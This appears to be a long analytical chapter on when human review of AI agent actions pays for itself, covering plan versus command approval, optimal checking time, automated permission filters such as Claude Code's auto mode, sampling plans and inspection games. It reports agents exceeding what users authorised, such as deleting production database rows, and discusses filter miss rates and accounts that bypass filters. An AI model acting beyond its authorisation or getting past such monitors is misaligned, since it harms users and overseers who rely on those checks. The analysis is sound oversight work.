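Coding agents often let users either approve a plan before work starts or approve commands one at a time. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which may be true. But a rejection rate also depends on how often the proposals are wrong, so these figures don't show which kind of review catches more errors.

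If users rejected 39 per cent of plans at random, they would catch only 39 per cent of the wrong ones. Anthropic tested how many dangerous commands people catch, but it reports no comparable test of plans, so we can't tell from these figures what share of wrong plans people catch.

The two reviews can also find different mistakes. If the agent plans to delete every account that has placed no order for a year, a reviewer may notice that some customers pay for a two-year subscription. She would probably not see this in a single deletion command. But the agent could type the wrong date into its script while carrying out a sound plan, and a reviewer who checks only the plan would not catch this before it reached the live database. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

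A company could compare reviewing plans with reviewing commands by planting known errors in both. For each type of review, it should subtract the cost of all the reviews in a job from the loss they prevent, since a job may have one plan and dozens of commands.

The value of adding a gate after the plan also depends on how often the plan is wrong. In the deletion job, suppose there is already a gate just before the deletion. Adding one after the plan saves only about $2 per job if 1 plan in 100 is wrong, but about $50 if 1 in 20 is wrong.

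## Choosing between full review, partial checks, sampling and automated filters

Having a person read every plan or command in full is the most expensive kind of check. There are cheaper ones. The reviewer can stop after a few minutes, a program can check the actions first and pass on the suspicious ones, or someone can check a random sample. The same inequality applies to them all. A check is worth its cost when

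p × (share of the loss it prevents) × L > cost of the check per action

For a full review, the share is d and the cost is c. If several checks pass this test, the company should choose the one with the largest gap between the two sides.

### How long to keep checking

Lijo derives the point at which another minute of checking no longer pays for itself. He counts everything in minutes, including losses, and his symbols need translating. He writes q for the error probability, which is p here, and c for the loss from a missed error, which is L here. His κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. (In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the same letter stood for speed, so a higher κ was better. Here it is worse.)

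If the reviewer searches steadily for V minutes, her catch rate is

d = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

She finds 63 per cent of errors in the first κ minutes, 63 per cent of the rest in the next κ minutes, and so on. The average cost of an action is her time, plus the cost of repairing the errors she finds, plus the loss from those she misses:

V + pdR + p(1 − d)L

Substituting for d gives

V + pR + p(L − R)e^(−V/κ)

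Each further minute adds 1 to the first term and reduces the last term by p(L − R)e^(−V/κ)/κ. She should stop when the two are equal, which happens at

V = κ ln(p / p₀), where p₀ = κ / (L − R)

If the error probability p is below the break-even point p₀, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves, so the reviewer shouldn't check at all. Above p₀, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of p.

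In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if she misses it. Checking is then worthwhile above an error rate of 5/590, which is the 0.85 per cent mentioned earlier:

| Error probability before checking | Best checking time | Catch rate | Errors that still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
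| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

A better model saves the reviewer time, but the share of actions that go through with an error stays the same until the model is good enough to need no checking. The reviewer stops when the chance that an error remains is too low to justify the cost of another minute. She stops at the same chance whether it started at 20 per cent or 2 per cent, but she gets there sooner from 2 per cent.

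The company can reduce the number of errors that get through by making them easier to find. Suppose it improves the approval screen so that finding an error takes 2.5 minutes instead of 5. At an error probability of 10 per cent, the best checking time falls from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes, and the rate of missed errors falls from 0.85 to 0.42 per cent. With the original screen, a model that made half as many errors would save only 3.5 minutes of checking and leave the rate of missed errors at 0.85 per cent.

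The same method can improve the database review. Half an hour of reading catches 70 per cent of errors, so κ is about 25 minutes. With L at $60,000, p at 0.5 per cent and the reviewer's time at $1 a minute, the best reading time is about 62 minutes. That would catch 92 per cent of errors and raise the average gain per review from $170 to about $203. For a $400 refund, increasing the reading time from 75 seconds to the best time of 88 seconds gains only 2 cents.

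Lijo's model leaves out the fixed cost of a review, which for a database change is $10 in interruption, delay and evidence. With that cost included, no review is worthwhile below an error probability of about 0.09 per cent, and a worthwhile review lasts at least 19 minutes. A very short review would therefore cost more than it saves.

These results assume that searching keeps finding errors at a steady rate. If the evidence on the screen doesn't reveal an error, another half hour of checking won't help. Lijo also found that checking time stopped following the logarithm when he used other plausible search curves. He has not tested with people whether the rate of missed errors stays the same as models improve.

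### When the stated error rate is wrong

To choose how long to check, a reviewer needs an estimate of p. Lijo tested the effect of a wrong estimate in 540 sessions with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The AI checked one-page briefs containing nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The AI could look up one line of a report at a time, and it was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client as 10 hours lost. Nine lookups covered every line, so a full check took 27 minutes and broke even at an error rate of 4.5 per cent.

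When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96 per cent of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2 per cent it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and from 10 per cent upwards it always checked everything. A partial check would sometimes have been better. One lookup caught 32 per cent of the planted errors, so at an error rate of 5 per cent it would have saved 9.6 minutes on average and taken 3, a net saving of 6.6 minutes. The full check would have saved 30 minutes and taken 27, a net saving of 3.

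Lijo then told the reviewer that 3 per cent of the drafts were wrong when the true rate was 30 per cent. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost an average of 135 minutes to missed errors.

The reviewer's decision was reasonable given its instructions, because at an error rate of 3 per cent a full check takes 27 minutes and saves only 18. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the brief. But the number Lijo had given it was wrong, and a warning to treat that number as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the number unverified and then checked nothing.

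The experiment covers one model on one kind of task, with the costs written into its instructions, so it isn't evidence about human reviewers. But the cost model suggests that anyone who uses an estimated error rate to decide how much to check will lose more by trusting the agent too much than by trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, where the error rate is 10 per cent, an estimate ten times too low saves about 12 minutes of work at first but loses 33.5 minutes overall. An estimate ten times too high loses only 7 minutes. If the company thinks that 1 per cent and 10 per cent are equally likely, it should give its reviewers the average, 5.5 per cent, which leads to a checking time much closer to that for 10 per cent than for 1 per cent.

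### Letting a program check first

An *automated filter* is a rule or model that checks each action and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. For example, a rule might block any second refund for the same order.

A filter makes two kinds of mistake. Its *miss rate* (m) is the share of wrong actions that it allows, and its *false-alarm rate* (a) is the share of right actions that it flags. If running it costs g per action and a person reviews everything it flags, the average cost per action has three parts:

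1. The filter costs g.
2. The reviews cost c × [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a], because the filter flags a share 1 − m of the wrong actions and a share a of the right ones.
3. The errors that get past either the filter or the reviewer cost pL × [m + (1 − m)(1 − d)].

Comparing the total with pL, the cost of having no check, the arrangement is worthwhile when

p(1 − m)dL > g + c × [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a]

It prevents a share (1 − m)d of the loss, less than the share d the same reviewer would prevent by reading everything, but she has far less to read.

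Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated filter for Claude Code's actions. Edits inside the user's project and actions that only read data skip the filter's model. For everything else, the model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it checks again with longer reasoning. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

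The first stage alone flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 6.6 per cent of the dangerous actions in a separate test set. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4 per cent but misses rose to 17 per cent.

Suppose the company had a refund filter that had these rates and cost one cent per refund. The table covers 10,000 refunds of $400 each, 100 of them wrong. A review costs $2 and catches 60 per cent of errors. A correct refund that the filter blocks costs $20 to sort out. Amounts in the table are rounded to the nearest $100.

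| Check | Refunds a person reviews | Wrong refunds paid | Cost of checking and false blocks | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Person reviews everything | 10,000 | 40 | $20,000 | $16,000 | $36,000 |
| First stage, then person | 935 | 44 | $2,000 | $17,600 | $19,600 |
| Both stages, then person | 123 | 50 | $300 | $20,100 | $20,400 |
| Both stages, filter blocks on its own | 0 | 17 | $900 | $6,800 | $7,700 |

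The reviewer reads less than a tenth of the refunds when the first stage filters them for her, and only four more errors get through than if she read them all. Adding the second stage saves about $1,600 in reviews but lets through six more errors, which cost about $2,500. A filter that sends refunds to a reviewer should therefore flag more of them than one that blocks refunds on its own, because a false alarm costs a $2 review instead of a $20 complaint.

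The last row, the filter on its own, is by far the cheapest because the reviewer approves 40 per cent of the wrong refunds the filter has caught. After a filter this good, her main use is to release the 40 correct refunds it flagged. To do better than the filter alone, she would have to catch more than 98 per cent of the wrong refunds it sends her. She would probably catch more than 60 per cent, because two-thirds of the refunds she sees would now be wrong and people notice common errors more easily than rare ones, but 98 per cent would be hard to reach.

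If a false block costs much more than $20, human review becomes more useful. For a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the flagged errors, the break-even cost of a false block is about $90. Claude Code instead keeps the cost of a false block low by letting the agent try another route. The agent usually finds one, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

False alarms also add up over a task. At 0.4 per cent per action, a task with 100 checked actions has about a one in three chance of at least one. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) counts false alarms by task for models that decide in advance which permissions an agent needs. One model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 per cent of tasks. Another did so in 11 per cent but left more risk from permissions the agent didn't need.

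### How well Claude Code's filter works

The 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 10 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up some proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

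The filter did better on the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted for its 1,053 paid testers, blocking 937 (89 per cent). Testers approved 800 of those 937. If the filter had only flagged commands for the testers to review, and they had made the same decisions, the two together would have stopped just 137. Testers might have been more careful with a command that came with a warning, but the experiment didn't test this.

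Having people check the commands the filter allowed would also have achieved little. The filter allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers caught 6 of those, about 5 per cent. If people and the filter made their mistakes independently, testers would have caught about 16. As with two inspectors in a row, a company can't multiply the two miss rates to estimate how much would get past both checks.

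Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the filter. Another model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own approval method, so people who approve manually may have given the agent riskier work. Both figures cover only flagged sessions, and serious harm must be much rarer among sessions in general.

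*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the filter on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found far more misses than Anthropic had reported. Anthropic says the filter may be a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully. Even so, by November 2026 it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

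None of these tests measured whether a filter can catch a wrong refund. Claude Code's filter checks for actions that are destructive or that the user hasn't authorised, and a refund of $400 instead of $40 may be neither. Before relying on a filter, the company should plant its own past errors in the input and count how many the filter stops, as it would for a human reviewer.

### Setting the filter's threshold

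Many filters score each action, and the company has to decide how high a score is enough. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, set this threshold from expert judgements. In their system, one model answers a question and another scores the answer. If the score is too low, the first model tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the question goes to an expert.

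Before the system goes live, experts grade a sample of the answers it would have released under different settings of the threshold and number of attempts. A statistical test then keeps only the settings for which the grades are strong evidence that the error rate is below a chosen limit. The test corrects for the chance that some of the many settings look good by luck. The company uses the remaining setting that releases the most answers.

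On questions about financial reports, with an error limit of 5 per cent, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.50 to 24.17 per cent as experts graded more answers. The error rate among released answers stayed at about 1.20 per cent. Simpler rules that released answers with consistently high scores from the second model either broke the limit or released at most 1.30 per cent of answers, so a high score was not enough evidence that an answer was right.

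The error rate among actions just above the filter's release threshold should be below the break-even point p*. Applying that limit to the average error rate of all released actions isn't quite the cheapest policy. Suppose p* is 2 per cent, and a filter could release 900 actions with an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 with an error rate of 8 per cent. The average would be only 1.7 per cent, but the company should still have a person review the 100. Showing that the error rate just above the threshold is below p* takes more graded examples than showing that the average is.

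A company can also use a cheap filter to decide what a more expensive one reviews. In *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a small decision model screens the work of several agents, and a larger model reviews only what the small one flags. The small model caught 91 to 95 per cent of the errors that the researchers had inserted, and the larger model used 15 to 22 per cent fewer tokens (units of text) than when it judged everything.

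### Dodge's sampling plan

Manufacturers have long used sampling to avoid inspecting every item. In 1943, H. F. Dodge of the Bell Telephone System published a plan for goods that come off a production line one after another. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the steps:

1. Inspect every item until a fixed number in a row are free of defects.
2. Then inspect only a random fraction of the items.
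3. After finding a defect, go back to inspecting every item.

The aim, as Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, puts it, is to hold the percentage of defects in accepted goods to "some prescribed low figure". If i is the required clean run and s is the fraction sampled afterwards, and inspectors find every defect in the items they check, the long-run share of items inspected is

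s / [s + (1 − s)(1 − p)^i]

Suppose the company reviews refunds this way before paying them. It requires 100 clean refunds in a row and then reviews 1 in 10:

| Error probability | Share reviewed | Wrong refunds that get through, as a share of all refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

The amount of review adjusts to the agent's performance. If the agent gets much worse, the reviewer keeps finding errors and rarely leaves the first step. The share of wrong refunds that get through peaks at about 1.1 per cent, when p is about 2 per cent.

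That limit holds if the process is in statistical control, which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines as having a constant error probability and independent errors. In *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, Lieberman (1953) proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but that limit can be much higher. Suppose a fraudster can tell when the company has switched to sampling and sends bad requests only then. On average, 9 would get through before the reviewer sampled one, and 100 clean refunds would follow under full review. Wrong refunds would make up 9 in 110, or about 8 per cent.

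Errors may cluster even when their average is within the limit. Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, warned of this in related plans, including one in which the inspector returns to full inspection only when the running total of defects gets too high for the number of items checked. After a long clean stretch, many bad items can pass before this happens. A company that monitors its agent's average error rate since launch would have the same problem, so it should look at recent actions separately.

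A clean run is also weaker evidence here than in a single planned audit. An agent with an error rate of 5 per cent has a 2 per cent chance of getting all of its next 75 refunds right. But if the reviewer keeps checking until she sees 75 clean refunds in a row, the same agent will pass after about 900 refunds on average. The continued sampling catches an agent that passed by luck.

### What sampling is for

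If p is steady and known, sampling is never the cheapest choice, for the reason behind Deming's all-or-none rule. *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* (Brown and Rutemiller, 1974) gives the example of a factory where 4 per cent of parts are defective. Inspecting every part costs $1.60 per part, including replacements, while a sampling plan from a US military standard costs $1.36. The paper doesn't give the cost of no inspection, but a missed defect costs $30, so it would be 4 per cent of $30, or $1.20 per part.

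Brown and Rutemiller explain that sampling is meant to guard against a sudden increase in p. The company can sample actions it doesn't review beforehand for the same reason. For example, it could spend $24 each evening auditing 12 of the day's 240 small refunds, which average $50. If the agent misreads a change in the returns policy and starts getting 20 per cent of these refunds wrong, the company loses $2,400 a day. The audit has a 93 per cent chance of finding a wrong refund on the first evening. If the company would otherwise have taken two weeks to notice, the audit saves about $31,000. It costs under $9,000 a year, so it is worthwhile if a failure like this happens at least once every three and a half years.

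Sampling actions after they happen can stop a mistake from repeating, and it can help recover some money if the company acts quickly. It can't prevent the first error, and it misses errors outside the sample unless someone uses the findings to look for them. This makes it nearly useless for the database changes. At an error probability of 0.5 per cent and five changes a day, the agent makes a bad change about every 40 days. An auditor who checks one change in five would take about 200 days on average to find a bad one. By then, the company could expect to have had five bad changes and lost $300,000.

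A sampling plan also needs rules for acting on the results. The military standard for inspecting goods in batches requires tighter inspection when two of the last five batches fail, and allows it to be relaxed after five passes in a row. If inspection is still tight after ten batches, sampling stops and the manufacturer has to fix the process. A company could treat each day's refunds as a batch and pause the agent if inspection is still tight after ten days.

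### Matching the check to the action

An automated filter can be worthwhile for much smaller losses than human review. A filter that blocks refunds without human involvement and has Claude Code's error rates would cost about 9 cents per refund, mostly from false blocks. It would break even at a loss of about $11 per wrong refund, compared with $333 for human review.

The filter also makes human review less valuable because it leaves fewer errors to find. If it stops 83 per cent of wrong refunds, about 0.17 per cent of the refunds it allows are wrong, and the cutoff for review rises from $333 to almost $2,000.

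For the database changes, the same filter would leave about 0.09 per cent of changes wrong, just below the 0.095 per cent at which the standard $40 review breaks even. The company should keep the review if the filter's miss rate is above about 19 per cent. Anthropic's 17 per cent figure is based on 52 cases, which are too few to distinguish it from 19 per cent and weren't database errors. The company could test the filter by planting 15 of its own past database errors. If the filter stopped all 15, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate was below 19 per cent.

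Draft edits cause an average loss of ten cents each, which is too little to justify any human review. An automatic check for broken links or wrong product names might cost one cent per edit, so it would break even if it prevented a tenth of that loss, ignoring false alarms.

| Combination | Check that suits it | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Many actions with an average loss (pL) below the review cost (c) | A cheap filter and a small audit afterwards | **Draft edits** (p = 2%, L = $5, c = $1, 2,000 a day): no review beforehand; a one-cent filter if it prevents more than 10% of the loss |
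| Many actions with varied losses, where pL is above c only for the largest | A filter on nearly all of them, a person for the largest and an audit of the rest | **Refunds** (p = 1%, L = the amount, c = $2, 300 a day): review above $333; with a filter proven on real refund errors, filter above $11 and review above almost $2,000 |
| Few actions with pL far above c | Full review, for as long as each extra minute pays | **Database changes** (p = 0.5%, L = $60,000, c = $40, 5 a day): about an hour of reading each, unless a tested restore or a proven filter cuts the expected loss |
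| Many actions with an unknown or recently changed p | Dodge's plan: full review until a clean run, then a sample | **Refunds after a model update**: review every refund until 100 in a row are right, then 1 in 10 |

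## Checking whether the average is a safe guide

Every recommendation so far compares the average cost of a check with the average loss it prevents. That comparison can mislead a company when a single loss would put it out of business, when the estimates are wrong, when the gate changes how carefully people work, or when somebody else bears the loss.

### A loss that ends the company

In the running example, a wrong draft edit costs the company $5. Suppose the agent's account can also publish documents, and each edit has a 1 in 10 million chance of publishing a confidential file. If that happened, the company would have to pay out $10 million, all the cash it has, and close.

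The average loss from this error is $1 per edit. A review costs $1 and catches 60 per cent of errors, so it prevents an average of 60 cents in losses, or 66 cents including the ordinary mistakes. By the break-even rule, the company should let the edits run without review.

But at 2,000 edits a day, the agent makes 7.3 million edits in ten years. The chance of at least one ruinous error in that time is

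1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^7,300,000 ≈ 52%

With review it is about 25 per cent. A company can make up for a $60,000 loss on a database change with later savings, but only if it is still in business.

One correction is to use the full cost of ruin as L. The $10 million is only the immediate payment. The owners also lose the business's future profits, and its staff and suppliers lose income. Review breaks even when the full cost is $1 / (0.0000001 × 0.6), or about $16.7 million, so it is worthwhile if closing the business destroys another $7 million of value.

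The owner may also be *risk-averse*, which means that she would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a large one. A common way to represent this is to value wealth by its logarithm, so that losing half of it is equally bad for a rich person and a poor one. If she has total wealth W, a loss of L then counts as much as small losses adding up to

W × ln(W / (W − L))

A $10 million loss counts as $21.5 million for an owner with $12 million, which makes review worthwhile even without the lost profits. The same loss counts as only $11.2 million for an owner with $50 million, and review still costs more than it saves.

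Not everyone accepts that risk aversion is rational, but *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss on either view. A gate that passes the test on averages is therefore still worthwhile for a risk-averse owner, who needs to recheck only the gates that fail it.

Insurance can make the average a reasonable guide again, because an insurer spreads the loss over many companies. The expected claim here is $730,000 a year, the same as the cost of reviewing every edit. If the premium is less than two-thirds above the expected claim, full insurance without review is cheaper than reviewing every edit and insuring the remaining risk. But an insurer may refuse to sell such a policy, and a payout would not make the file confidential again.

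A better solution may be to stop the agent from publishing at all. Suppose staff would then have to publish 20 finished documents a day themselves, at $2 each:

| Option | Daily cost | Average daily loss from publishing a confidential file | Chance of ruin in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $2,000 | 52% |
| Review every edit | $2,000 | $800 | 25% |
| Remove the permission to publish | $40 | $0 | 0% from this cause |

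To reduce the ten-year risk to 1 per cent by review alone, the reviewer would have to catch 98.6 per cent of these errors. Removing the permission is much cheaper and works better. It is the better choice even on a simple comparison of averages, so part of the earlier mistake was considering only two options.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

The company can't establish a probability of 1 in 10 million by counting errors, because by the rule of three that would take 30 million edits without an error, or 41 years. It has to argue for the figure from other estimates. For example, an engineer might estimate that the agent tries to publish a confidential file once in 10,000 edits, and that a filter in the publishing tool misses 1 such file in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10 million.

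Ord and his coauthors point out that such a figure is only the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. The overall probability is

(p if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (p if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent's account bypasses the filter. If it does, the error probability is 1 in 10,000, so the second term adds 1 in 10 million to p, doubling it. A review now saves $1.20 on average and costs $1, so a small doubt about the filter is enough to reverse the decision.

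A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss a particle collider's safety analysis, which had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, far above the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the argument.

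They distinguish three places to look for a flaw: the background theory, the model built from it and the calculation. In the publishing example, the engineer's multiplication is correct, but her model assumes that every file goes through the filter. Rechecking her arithmetic would not reveal this problem, but trying to publish a dozen dummy files from the agent's account probably would, with almost no effort.

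An independent safeguard also helps. If the company stores its confidential files where the agent can't read them, both that restriction and the filter have to fail before the agent can publish one. A second safeguard that relies on the same filter adds much less protection.

Extra uncertainty can raise or lower an estimate, but when the estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. The correction hardly matters for common errors. If the company estimates that 1 per cent of refunds are wrong, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true rate is 10 per cent raises its estimate only to 1.009 per cent.

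A more serious objection is that this reasoning could forbid almost anything, because nobody can completely rule out a disastrous flaw. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls this problem "Pascal's mugging" and replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but that doesn't help a company whose probability of disaster is tiny. Ord and colleagues argue, more usefully, that without a plausible mechanism an action is no more likely to cause a disaster than to prevent one, so the two possibilities cancel out. An account that can bypass a filter is a plausible mechanism, as was the unrestricted token in the PocketOS case.

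### Which uncertain number matters

Most of the company's estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or three. It can test whether this matters by changing one number at a time, which is called *sensitivity analysis*. For the 30 daily refunds for disputed damage, the company assumes an error probability of 5 per cent, a loss of $200 and a catch rate of 0.6. Each $4.50 review then saves $6 on average, a net gain of $1.50. But the loss might be $160 if some customers return the money, or $300 if wrong payments attract fraud.

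| Input | Low value | Gain per review | High value | Gain per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error probability | 2% | −$2.10 | 8% | $5.10 |
| Loss | $160 | $0.30 | $300 | $4.50 |
| Catch rate | 0.5 | $0.50 | 0.75 | $3.00 |

The error probability is the only input that reverses the decision when changed alone. The company should also test changing inputs together, because a loss of $160 combined with a catch rate of 0.5 turns the gain into a 50-cent loss.

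The company can then calculate whether a better estimate is worth paying for. Suppose the error probability is equally likely to be 2 or 8 per cent. If the company reviews these refunds without knowing which rate is correct, it gains an average of $1.50 each. If it knew the rate, it would review them only at 8 per cent, for an average gain of $2.55, so the information is worth $1.05 per refund, or about $11,500 a year. An audit of 200 past refunds should find about 4 errors at the lower rate or 16 at the higher one, which is enough to tell the rates apart in nearly all cases. At $10 per refund, the audit would cost $2,000, well below the value of the information.

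The database gate breaks even at a loss of $11,400. If nobody thinks the loss could be lower than that, a more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision to use the gate.

Until the audit is finished, the company should act on its best estimates. A wide range doesn't by itself favour review or no review. If the uncertainties in p, d and L are independent, multiplying their averages gives the correct average saving. The company has to use averages, not the most likely values. If a wrong database change costs $5,000 nine times out of ten and $555,000 the tenth time, the average is $60,000. An engineer who entered the usual $5,000 instead would remove a gate that the company should keep.

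The error probability and the loss may also be linked. A new kind of fraud, for example, could raise both, in which case multiplying their averages underestimates the saving from review.

### When a gate makes people less careful

The break-even formula uses the same error probability with and without a gate. But an engineer who writes requests for database changes may check them less thoroughly if she knows someone else will review them.

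If the gate raises the error probability from p₀ to p₁, it is worth its cost only when

p₀L > c + p₁(1 − d)L

Without the gate, a database change causes an average loss of $300. The gate stops being worthwhile if the error probability rises from 0.5 per cent to more than about 1.44 per cent, nearly three times as high. For a $400 refund, an increase from 1 to 1.25 per cent is enough to cancel the benefit. The company can test for such an increase by introducing the gate for a random half of its teams and comparing how many faulty requests each half submits.

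Review can also make people more careful if being caught has bad consequences for them. *Inspection games* are mathematical models of this situation, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone has followed a rule they have a reason to break.

Suppose the engineer gains g by skipping a required test and loses b if she is caught. A reviewer looks at a share q of her requests and catches a violation with probability d. Her expected gain from skipping the test is

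(1 − qd)g − qdb

Skipping it no longer pays when this is zero or less, which means that

q ≥ g / (d(g + b))

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the same rate in different symbols. If skipping the test saves the engineer $20 of her time, getting caught costs her $60, and the reviewer notices half of the missing tests, the company has to review half of her requests. Deming's all-or-none rule does not apply here because the error rate depends on how much the company checks.

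If d is below g / (g + b), even reviewing every request won't deter the engineer. In this example, that happens when the reviewer notices fewer than a quarter of missing tests. At the 13.6 per cent catch rate of Anthropic's testers, reviewing every request would deter her only if being caught cost her at least $127.

False alarms weaken deterrence further, as *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) shows with a model of arms control. If the reviewer wrongly accuses the engineer in 5 per cent of the reviews where she did run the test, and each accusation costs her $60, honest work becomes less attractive and the required inspection rate rises from 50 to 54 per cent.

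The company also has to keep checking even when it finds nothing. If managers review requests only when the error rate is high enough to justify the cost, they will stop once people become careful, and people will then become careless again. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) explain in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* that, in the standard model, the violation rate settles at the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for a catch. This is a break-even error probability in the terms used here. In that model, a heavier penalty means the inspector needs to check less often, but it does not reduce violations.

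Their own model has a limited number of people, who copy whoever is doing better. In its simulations, heavy penalties do suppress violations, except when inspectors are extremely rare. This makes the standard result less certain, but a simulation of imitation doesn't show how a company's engineers will behave.

A company can avoid the cycle by choosing an inspection rate in advance, announcing it and sticking to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that when an inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as the inspector has inspections left. If everyone knows that the reviewer reads only the first 80 requests of the day, anyone can skip a test on the 81st without the reviewer seeing it.

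Avenhaus applies the theory to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. The required inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine, because inspectors catch every passenger they check who has no ticket. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. But if they checked everybody, everybody would pay and the inspectors would collect no fines. Similarly, a gate that never catches anything might be useless, or it might be the reason people are careful. The company could find out by removing the gate for a random group of requests and auditing those requests afterwards.

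All this assumes that the person knows the inspection rate, compares the gain with the penalty and chooses deliberately. That may be true of a fraudster or an engineer under time pressure, but not of an agent that misreads an order number, and fining the software would have no effect. The chapter *Inspector Leadership* acknowledges that most inspected parties comply in practice. Avenhaus replies that a model has to consider violations to show that inspection makes compliance the better choice. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't justify using the formula for ordinary mistakes.

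### Losses that fall on other people

If a company owes a customer $85 and its agent pays her $40, the company's accounts show a gain of $45. A company that counts only its own losses would never pay for a review to prevent this error.

Larger harms raise the same problem. Suppose the agent also sends customers copies of their account data, and 1 copy in 1,000 goes to the wrong person. Each mistake costs the company $500 and the customer $5,000. A $2 review that catches 60 per cent of these mistakes prevents an average of 30 cents in losses to the company, or $3.30 when customers' losses are counted too. The review is worthwhile only if L includes both losses.

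The break-even formula still works when it includes other people's losses, and compensation or fines can make the company pay for them. But a company that can't pay a large claim won't bear all of the loss it causes, so it has less reason to prevent it. An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed. Savings of $2 on each of thousands of customers can outweigh a $5,000 loss to one of them, but they don't help that customer.

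The EU's AI Act sets some duties that apply whether or not review saves money. Article 14, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. INNOQ's *Article 14* summarises the duty as enabling people to monitor, understand, intervene in and override the system.

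Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every action. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, it requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, border control and asylum.

These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the original dates. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities.

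European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared. The new dates are fixed, so a company can't count on another delay if the remaining standards are late.

The operations agent's refunds and draft edits don't appear to be high-risk uses. If the company also had the agent rank job applicants, that would probably be another concern. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that, under draft European Commission guidance, a system can be high-risk even when a person formally makes the final decision, depending on how much the system influences that decision.

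Where the law requires human oversight, the company must provide it even if pdL is smaller than c. The company can still use the calculation to choose the cheapest form of oversight that meets the requirement.

### Review as a form of accountability

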